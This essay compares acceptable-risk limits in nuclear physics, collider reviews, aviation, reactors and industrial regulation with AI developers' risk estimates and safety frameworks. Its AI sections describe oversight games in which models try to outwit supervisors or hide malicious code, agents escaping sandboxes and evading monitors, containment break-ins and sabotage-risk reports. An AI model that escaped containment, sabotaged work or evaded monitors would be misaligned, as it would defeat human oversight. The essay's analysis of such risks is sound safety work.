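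### Compton's figure

The public first heard of the danger in 1959, when *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

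Later accounts often get this number wrong. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe rejected the number altogether. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations closely repeat Compton's 1956 memoir. But AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it.

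The calculations are a better reason to doubt the figure. They compared energy lost with energy gained, and a safety factor of 60 does not correspond to any particular probability of disaster. To get a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely the calculations were to be wrong, and no known document from the war records such a judgment.

The laws of physics either allow the air to ignite or do not, as Bethe said, but a scientist can still ask how likely she is to be mistaken about them. If a friend tosses a coin and covers it, the result is fixed, yet it still makes sense to call the chance of heads 50 percent. When Bethe called ignition impossible, he was making a claim about the atmosphere. A figure like Compton's would have to include the chance that Bethe was wrong.

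If Compton did set that limit, he accepted a substantial risk. AI Impacts multiplies the limit by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton was weighing the risk against the possibility that Germany would get the bomb first. To his credit, he would have named his limit before seeing the result of the calculation, as regulators of dangerous industries try to do.

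Only a small group of scientists and officials could have taken part in the decision. In Germany, the question did reach the head of state. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a star. Nautilus notes, however, that Germany failed to pursue a bomb seriously because its scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, not because of this risk.

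### The collider reviews

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. The machine smashes heavy nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. One fear was that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and had the right electric charge, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

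Brookhaven's director asked Wit Busza and three other physicists to review the danger. They thought that theory alone ruled out strangelets of this kind, but they also had evidence that did not depend on it. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, sometimes with more energy than the collider would produce. From the Moon's survival, they calculated upper bounds on the chance of disaster ranging from 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion), depending on their assumptions.

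One weakness of the comparison is that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would move very fast and might break apart before doing any harm, while one from a collider could be almost at rest. Arnon Dar and two colleagues, in a paper from the European laboratory CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar and his colleagues put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound."

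The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed the following year. The world had about 6 billion people, and 6 billion × 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. By the same arithmetic, the weakest bound that Busza and his colleagues gave corresponds to up to 60,000 expected deaths.

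Dar and his colleagues had offered their upper bound on the risk, 2 × 10⁻⁸, as proof of safety, so Kent could fairly ask whether it was low enough. Defenders of the collider can reply that he treated the bound as an estimate, and Dar and his colleagues did have good reasons to think the risk was far lower. Busza and his colleagues seem to have accepted Kent's point. AI Impacts reports that they called their bounds "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their paper, but declined in the final version to say what risk would be acceptable.

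Kent proposed his own limit, based on the radiation risks that regulators tolerate. He suggested that the chance of destroying the Earth should be below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or below 10⁻²² if future generations count. With 6 billion people alive, the first limit amounts to one expected death in about 170,000 years. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help settle the acceptable risk well in advance. Brookhaven had commissioned its review only about a year before the collider opened, apparently because of the press coverage.

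Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described another weakness of evidence from survival in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. They used the ages of planets instead. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many planets had been destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

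CERN reviewed its own, more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008. Its safety group estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's full experimental programs. The main fear this time was that the machine might make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once. In case they did not, other researchers calculated what would happen if cosmic rays made stable black holes on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. They found that any black hole that could threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see many that are very old.

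This case was stronger than the one for RHIC because it used more than one line of evidence. But it did not fully meet Kent's demand for independence, since four of the safety group's five members worked at CERN.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider as their main example in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that when an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake is much higher than one in a billion. The theory behind it might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might make an arithmetic error. An estimate of the risk to the public has to account for these possibilities.

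Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second the case in which it is flawed. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that an argument like theirs has a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 10⁻³. The total is

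(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the physicists calculated, and almost all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total. They would do better to look for a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If the second argument also had a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, independently of the first, and one sound argument was enough to keep the risk at 10⁻⁹, the total would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

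Small slips are common. AI Impacts describes the collider's bound of 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand," which is ten times too high, and Horgan's version of Compton's figure is nine times too low. Neither slip endangered anyone, but the physicists who worked on the bomb also made serious mistakes about fusion. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but it turned out to be very difficult.

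That mistake was on the side of safety, but a later one was not. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Used carelessly, the formula can make almost anything look dangerous, because nobody can measure the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, and anyone who wants to stop an experiment can choose a large number. The margin of safety helps to answer this complaint. The Trinity bomb fell short of heating enough air by a factor of about 100 million, so only an enormous error in the dangerous direction would have changed the physicists' conclusion. A risk of 10⁻³ given some flaw therefore looks much too high for Trinity, though it could be too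 low for an argument with a narrow margin.

### Whether anyone can do this for AI

In a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier," OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought the Trinity test might ignite the atmosphere but ran it anyway. He feared that competition between countries would lead AI developers to take similar risks. A critic on an online forum replied that Zhao had the history wrong, because the physicists had settled the question before the test and put the probability at zero "with reasonable certainty."

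The critic is mostly right. The calculations before Trinity pointed strongly against ignition, and nobody has found evidence that the scientists went ahead believing there was a serious chance of it. Calling the risk zero is still too strong, given the doubts that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put in writing a year later. But the corrected history makes the comparison worse for AI developers, because they have no equivalent of the physicists' calculation that energy losses would exceed energy gains even on pessimistic assumptions.

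The physicists could do this because they knew from nuclear physics which reactions were possible, the most energy each could release, and a limit on how often nuclei could fuse. They could exaggerate every quantity and still get an answer below the danger point. Nobody knows what the corresponding quantities would be for an AI system that might escape human control. AI Impacts similarly observes that the theory of intelligence lacks the strong foundation of nuclear physics. There is also no counterpart to the cosmic rays, because the experiment has not already happened millions of times in nature.

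Tegmark has nevertheless urged AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that a very advanced AI escapes human control. He published work toward such a number with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied a common proposal for controlling AI systems more capable than people, in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on.

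They treated each act of supervision as a game between a guard and an AI trying to outwit it. Each player gets an Elo score, the rating used in chess. If the guard's score in the game is lower by *d* points, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A supervisor whose score in a game is 400 points below its opponent's wins about 1 game in 11. To learn how these scores rise with general ability, the researchers had language models of different strengths play the social deduction game Mafia, a debate, a task in which one model hides malicious code from another, and a simulated war game. They then calculated that, against an AI 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the best chain of supervisors would succeed in 51.7 percent of cases in the debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10 percent with the hidden code and 9.4 percent in the war game.

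In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Tegmark had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Three of the four games imply that supervision would fail about 90 percent of the time. But inferring a loss of control of the world from failure at a game is a judgment that requires several further assumptions. The AI would have to try to escape. The games would have to resemble real supervision, and the trend would have to hold for systems far more capable than any the researchers tested. Other safeguards, such as limits on what the AI can reach, would also have to fail.

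The result also depends heavily on the 400-point gap. By the formula above, a guard 100 points behind would win 36 percent of the time, and a guard 800 points behind only 1 percent. Nobody knows how large the gap would be, so the study cannot support a precise figure for the risk of catastrophe. It is still useful because it shows that a popular plan for controlling AI could fail often and identifies what would make it fail less.

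Ord and his colleagues' formula applies to alarming estimates as well as reassuring ones. Suppose someone gives Tegmark's argument an even chance of being sound. If she would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent, her total is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. If she would otherwise put it at 50 percent, her total is 70 percent. Both totals are well below 90 percent but far above any limit the physicists discussed.

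The formula matters more when a developer claims that the risk is tiny. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe. Because no settled theory supports the calculation, 10 percent would be a low estimate of the chance that it is flawed. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent when the calculation is flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. Until the science improves, such a calculation cannot justify a claim of one in a million, however carefully the company does it.

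Companies can still make more limited arguments. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, based on evidence about the models' abilities, their behavior and the company's monitoring. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, but disputed some of the reasoning. The review provided some of the outside scrutiny Kent wanted, though the result was a verbal judgment instead of a number.

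A developer can also work out the worst case from what a model is able to reach, much as the physicists did from the energy a bomb could supply. A system with no connection to the outside world cannot attack anyone's computers, whatever its goals are. But this argument depends on the system actually being isolated, and in the break-ins disclosed in 2026, containment failed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Nobody has published the number of similar tests in which containment held, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it fails. Still, four failures among the leading companies in such a short time suggest that 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance that this kind of argument is flawed. Physically disconnecting the test computers, as well as blocking their access in software, would give a developer two safeguards that are less likely to fail for the same reason.

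## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

Once a developer has calculated a risk, someone has to decide whether it is low enough. The physicists Compton and Kent reportedly chose limits more than a billion times apart for the risk of ending the world, with Compton's at three in a million and Kent's at 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear reactors have more experience setting such limits, and they often started from the risks people already tolerated.

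### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to learn from accident records how much risk people accept. He assumed that the deaths a society has tolerated in the past show what it will tolerate in the future. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his best-known finding, that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Starr also found that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

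Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different answers. For voluntary activities, they found that doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5, whereas Starr had found 8. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit to measure. Without that point, doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by 64. The two new curves crossed, so no constant ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risks. The results also depended on rough estimates. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method.

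People can also live with a risk for decades without accepting it. By Starr's method, lead in exhaust fumes would have counted as an accepted risk, though few Americans knew how dangerous it was. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents considered many of the existing risks too high.

Starr's general point has held up better than his number. Otway and Cohen agreed that people seem more willing to accept a danger they can control or avoid. Official limits often reflect this preference, but with a ratio much smaller than 1,000.

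### The British scheme

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. A risk in between is tolerable only if the company keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

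Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, or one expected death per century. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing 0.1 expected deaths. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company could refuse to pay £300,000 for it. Under ALARP, it would probably have to pay, because £300,000 is not grossly more than £200,000. It could refuse if the valve cost £5 million.

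HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite." In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. ALARP therefore matters more in practice than the limits do, though HSE still publishes the scheme as the approach its inspectors use. HSE also expects companies to follow recognized good practice whatever their risk estimates show, and finds that this is enough to control most hazards. A regulator of frontier AI could not rely on good practice to the same extent, because the field is too young to have many practices that experts agree on.

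A low probability of death does not always make a risk acceptable. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of dying from gas in the home was about 1 in 1.5 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive still enforced the gas safety rules firmly, because some landlords were endangering their tenants to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure that could destroy a large airliner be "extremely improbable." They interpret this as a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of flight. The number came from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most 10⁻⁷ system-related accidents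 per hour. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹.

Engineers check a limit of one failure per billion flight hours by combining the failure rates of parts, because confirming it in flight with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without the failure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion.

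This method depends on what engineers assume about people as well as parts. Boeing judged that a fault in the 737 MAX's automatic trim system would be less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. Two crews were unable to do so in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

Nuclear regulators use similar calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of severe core damage below 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year. In 1986 it also proposed a guideline of 10⁻⁶ a year for a large release of radioactive material. The second number is lower because the containment building should hold the radioactive material in most cases of core damage.

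Power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American target of one per 10,000. Five is a small number to draw conclusions from, and the designers of many of these reactors never worked to that target. But Fukushima shows how a risk calculation can go wrong. A single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once, so an engineer who had treated their failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

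### Accidental nuclear explosions

In the 1950s the US military tried to set a limit on the risk of its own nuclear weapons exploding by accident. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a secret study, examined how often the country could tolerate such an explosion.

The study took its limits from earlier work by the Army, whose analysts had looked at 50 years of American disasters, such as earthquakes and floods, and worked out what size of nuclear explosion would do the same damage. They reasoned that the country had survived disasters at that rate and could do so again. For peacetime they proposed roughly a tenth of the historical rate. This allowed a bomb of more than 10 megatons to explode by accident once in 100,000 years. The limit was once in 500 years for weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons, a range that includes the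 Hiroshima bomb, and once in 125 years for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons.

In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Stanford professor Martin Hellman inferred that these numbers were meant to keep accidental explosions from killing more Americans per year, on average, than natural disasters do, or about 500. The limit for the largest bombs would then make sense only if one explosion killed 50 million people, a figure he called ridiculously high. His calculation leaves out the reduction to a tenth of the historical rate, which would lower the figure to 5 million. But he is right that the numbers are hard to justify, and the Project itself called them debatable. It expected people to see an earthquake as unavoidable but to blame the military for a nuclear accident.

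The Project also assumed, based on what it called "educated guesses", that human error would cause ten times as many accidental explosions as faulty parts. Limits based on such guesses can look more precise than they are.

Hellman extended the same rule to nuclear war. If a full-scale war would kill 100 million Americans, its probability should be at most 1 in 200,000 a year. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, he estimated that the actual risk was at least 100 times higher.

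### Why many deaths at once count for more

Many people would rather live with frequent small accidents than with a rare large one, and regulators tend to share this preference. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards, quotes legal advice that decisions about whether costs are "grossly disproportionate" should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go."

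There are good reasons for this. A town can recover more easily from losing one firefighter than from losing the whole brigade. A large disaster can destroy the families, hospitals and businesses that survivors depend on, and make the public distrust an entire industry. Estimates for rare disasters are also less reliable, because there are fewer cases to learn from.

The opposing argument is that each victim loses just as much in a small accident as in a large one. Money spent making a rare explosion even rarer might save more lives if it went to road safety instead. HSE has not fully settled this question. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce a risk solely because many people could die at once.

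HSE nevertheless regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. It is partly a political decision, because ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable after the site had been improved and Parliament had discussed the reports.

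To apply the criterion to larger disasters, one can multiply the frequency by the number of deaths and hold the result constant. For the 50 deaths, it is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year. For a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, the limit would be

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year,

or about 1 in 800 billion. This calculation gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. Dutch officials have used a stricter rule for industrial sites, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. If the British criterion followed that rule, the limit for human extinction would be about 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year.

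HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to 8 billion shows what a consistent rule would imply, but nobody has adopted that rule.

Applying the British scheme's limit for an individual member of the public gives a much more lenient result. If a disaster would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would be just tolerable, as long as the developer kept reducing it. This limit is 80 million times higher than the one calculated from HSE's criterion for large accidents, because it doesn't depend on how many people would die together.

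### The probabilities AI executives have stated

The heads of some AI companies have given risk estimates far above either limit. In a 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that."

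These numbers have no stated time period. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year, which is about 50 times the lenient limit and 4 billion times the strict one. Amodei's estimate also covered misuse and conflict between nations, and many of those outcomes would leave most people alive. But even if human extinction made up only a tenth of his lowest figure, its yearly risk would be about five times the lenient limit.

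In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and how societies govern the technology. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster," and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

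Amodei is right that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't fixed, but a nuclear reactor's risk also depends on how well the owner builds and maintains it. A regulator therefore sets a limit, and the owner has to make the choices that keep the risk below it. An AI developer could still say how likely a catastrophe is under its current plans and how likely it would be with more safeguards. The public would then know how much those safeguards would reduce the risk. Amodei's essay does favor legal requirements for risk assessment.

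A stronger objection is that these executives are guessing, while aviation engineers work from measured failure rates. A person who says 10 percent may mean little more than that he is worried and unsure, so his number should not be treated as a measured rate. Still, the true risk would have to be about 50 times lower than his guess to meet even the lenient limit. And if a reactor's owner told a regulator that he could only guess at the risk, and that his guess was 10 percent, the regulator would not treat that uncertainty as a reason to grant a license.

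### Capability thresholds

Most leading AI companies set capability thresholds rather than limits on the probability of harm. This is like requiring better brakes on any car that can go faster than 100 miles per hour. An inspector can check a car's top speed more easily than its chance of a fatal crash, but the rule does not set an acceptable number of deaths.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at each level.

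Other companies set their thresholds differently, and no set of thresholds is generally accepted. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the published ones. Magic, a small AI company, asks whether its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread losses from automated scams. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale," without giving a number.

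The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can test for it before anyone gets hurt. But the company also has to know how much danger the capability creates and how much its safeguards reduce that danger. Otherwise it could follow its own rules and still impose an unacceptable risk.

### A baseline that moves

Companies also use marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. This can be reasonable, because a developer should not be held responsible for a danger that would be just as great without its model. For example, if a model only repeats instructions from a textbook in every university library, withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

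The difficulty is that "what already exists" can include other AI models. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said that if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 0.1 percent a year. Each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth, and every company uses the full allowance. The risk then grows like this:

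| Release | Yearly risk before | Risk added | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100% | 0.010% | 0.110% |
| 8th | 0.195% | 0.019% | 0.214% |
| 16th | 0.418% | 0.042% | 0.459% |
| 24th | 0.895% | 0.090% | 0.985% |

If each release raises the risk by a tenth over the level left by the previous one, every company can truthfully say that it added only a tenth, but after 24 releases the risk is almost ten times what it was. The last release alone adds nearly as much risk as there was at the start. If the risk started at 0.1 percent and the companies had agreed on a total limit of 0.2 percent, the eighth release would exceed that limit. NASA made a similar mistake with the shuttle's O-rings when it treated the damage from one flight as the starting point for judging the next.

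HSE avoids part of this problem by assessing all of a company's chemical units at one location together, so the company cannot divide a dangerous site into small pieces that each look safe. For AI, a regulator would also have to add up the risks from different companies, since criminals can choose any company's model.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

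None of the companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind gave no criteria for accepting the risk from misaligned models, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

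These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. The rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here but well below it in another assessment that considered more than the frameworks. Most of the researchers worked for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. None of this affects the finding about probability, because a reader can check whether a document contains a number.

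Ziosi and colleagues warn that some new safety practices in AI may undermine established ways of managing risk. Assessing marginal risk may be an example, since it lets a company judge its safeguards against its competitors' instead of against a fixed standard.

### A proposal for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to turn the companies' differently worded thresholds into common minimum standards that outsiders could check. A company could still set stricter thresholds for itself.

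For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a certain attack, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, the expected harm is $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The next step is to adjust for how the company releases the model. If giving it only to vetted customers cut its effect to a fifth, it would add $40 million. Publishing the weights could push the figure above $200 million, because users could remove the safeguards.

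One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to break it into steps that must all work. If each of three steps has a 50 percent chance of working, the attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, the attack succeeds 34 percent of the time, nearly three times as often.

This method also deals with the moving baseline. It measures the harm against a world without AI, so a company could not make its model look harmless by comparing it with a competitor's.

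The numbers needed to set a limit are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues take global losses from cybercrime to be about $500 billion a year, but the estimate they rely on ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other values themselves, as illustrations. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons.

The threshold for AI that automates AI research is different, because such AI could worsen many dangers at once. Setting it means choosing a measure of AI progress and establishing its usual rate. A model would cross the threshold if progress then became clearly faster than usual. Such an acceleration is easier to check than expected harm, but it is a warning sign and does not limit the probability of a disaster.

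AI laws have so far set thresholds for the severity of harm, but not for its acceptable probability. California and New York require large AI developers to address risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The criterion used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also starts at about 50 deaths, but it limits how often such an accident may happen.

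### What still prevents probability limits

The calculations behind nuclear limits go back to a 1975 study of American reactors. Its analysts listed the ways a reactor could fail, broke each into smaller events such as a stuck valve or an operator error, and combined the probabilities of those events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. Analysts have to specify most of the failures in advance, but a general-purpose model can do many things in many settings, and people often cannot see how it reaches a decision. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modeling risk, but experts do not agree on what those are.

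Safeguards for AI may fail together more often than valves do, because an AI agent can search for ways around them. An agent trying to escape a sandbox can try many routes until one works, and the same ability may help it avoid a monitor. Multiplying the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitor as if they were independent could therefore make the risk look far too low.

Researchers have suggested estimating AI risk in broad bands instead of single numbers. They have also suggested using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts can update these networks after a new test or incident. Both methods make the assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them. But many of the probabilities would still come from experts' judgment, and there have been no AI catastrophes to check them against.

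Nuclear regulators reduced a similar problem by setting a target for core damage, which comes before most of the possible deaths and is easier to analyze. AI developers could set limits on failures they can already count. For example, a company could require that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with such a limit. A company could also limit how often agents break into outside systems during tests, which happened in about 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first review. An outside inspector with access to the records could check whether the company had kept to a limit on such incidents, but the limit would not show how likely a catastrophe is, since a future model might behave quite differently.

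## The precautionary principle and the case against it

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is of little use when nobody can estimate that probability. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding what to do in that situation. Supporters often summarize it as "better safe than sorry." Few people would dispute that, but people disagree about how much evidence of danger should trigger a precaution, how much society should give up for it, and who should bear the burden of proof.

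### From German law to Wingspread

In the mid-1970s West Germany based its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. Its 1974 clean-air law, for example, required factory owners to use up-to-date technology as a precaution, even if nobody had shown that their factory's emissions were making anyone ill.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein describes how the idea spread through international agreements. In 1982 the United Nations adopted the World Charter for Nature, which stated that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." In 1987 ministers meeting in London accepted that they might have to restrict the most dangerous pollutants in the North Sea before scientists had clear proof of harm.

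The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding statement. It leaves out Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reprints both statements.

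The European Commission endorsed the principle in 2000 but told officials to keep measures proportionate and to examine their costs and benefits. American officials were more skeptical, and one compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. In practice, neither side was more cautious about everything. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

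Supporters of the principle rely heavily on history. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Leaded gasoline similarly stayed on sale for decades after Yandell Henderson warned about it.

### Three versions

People who invoke the principle can mean very different things by it. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, and a few early studies suggest it might cause cancer.

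Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a harm is not a good enough reason to do nothing about it. A regulator may restrict a pesticide before anyone has proved that it is dangerous, but doesn't have to. Sunstein considers this a truism, though a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was sure to be a real problem.

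The burden-of-proof version bars the company from selling the pesticide until it has shown that the product is safe. A regulator can set a standard of proof below absolute certainty, which is impossible to reach. Critics often assume that the company would need certainty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misconception for this reason. This version has the advantage of giving the company a reason to study its own product. If the law treats the pesticide as safe until someone proves otherwise, the company may prefer not to study it.

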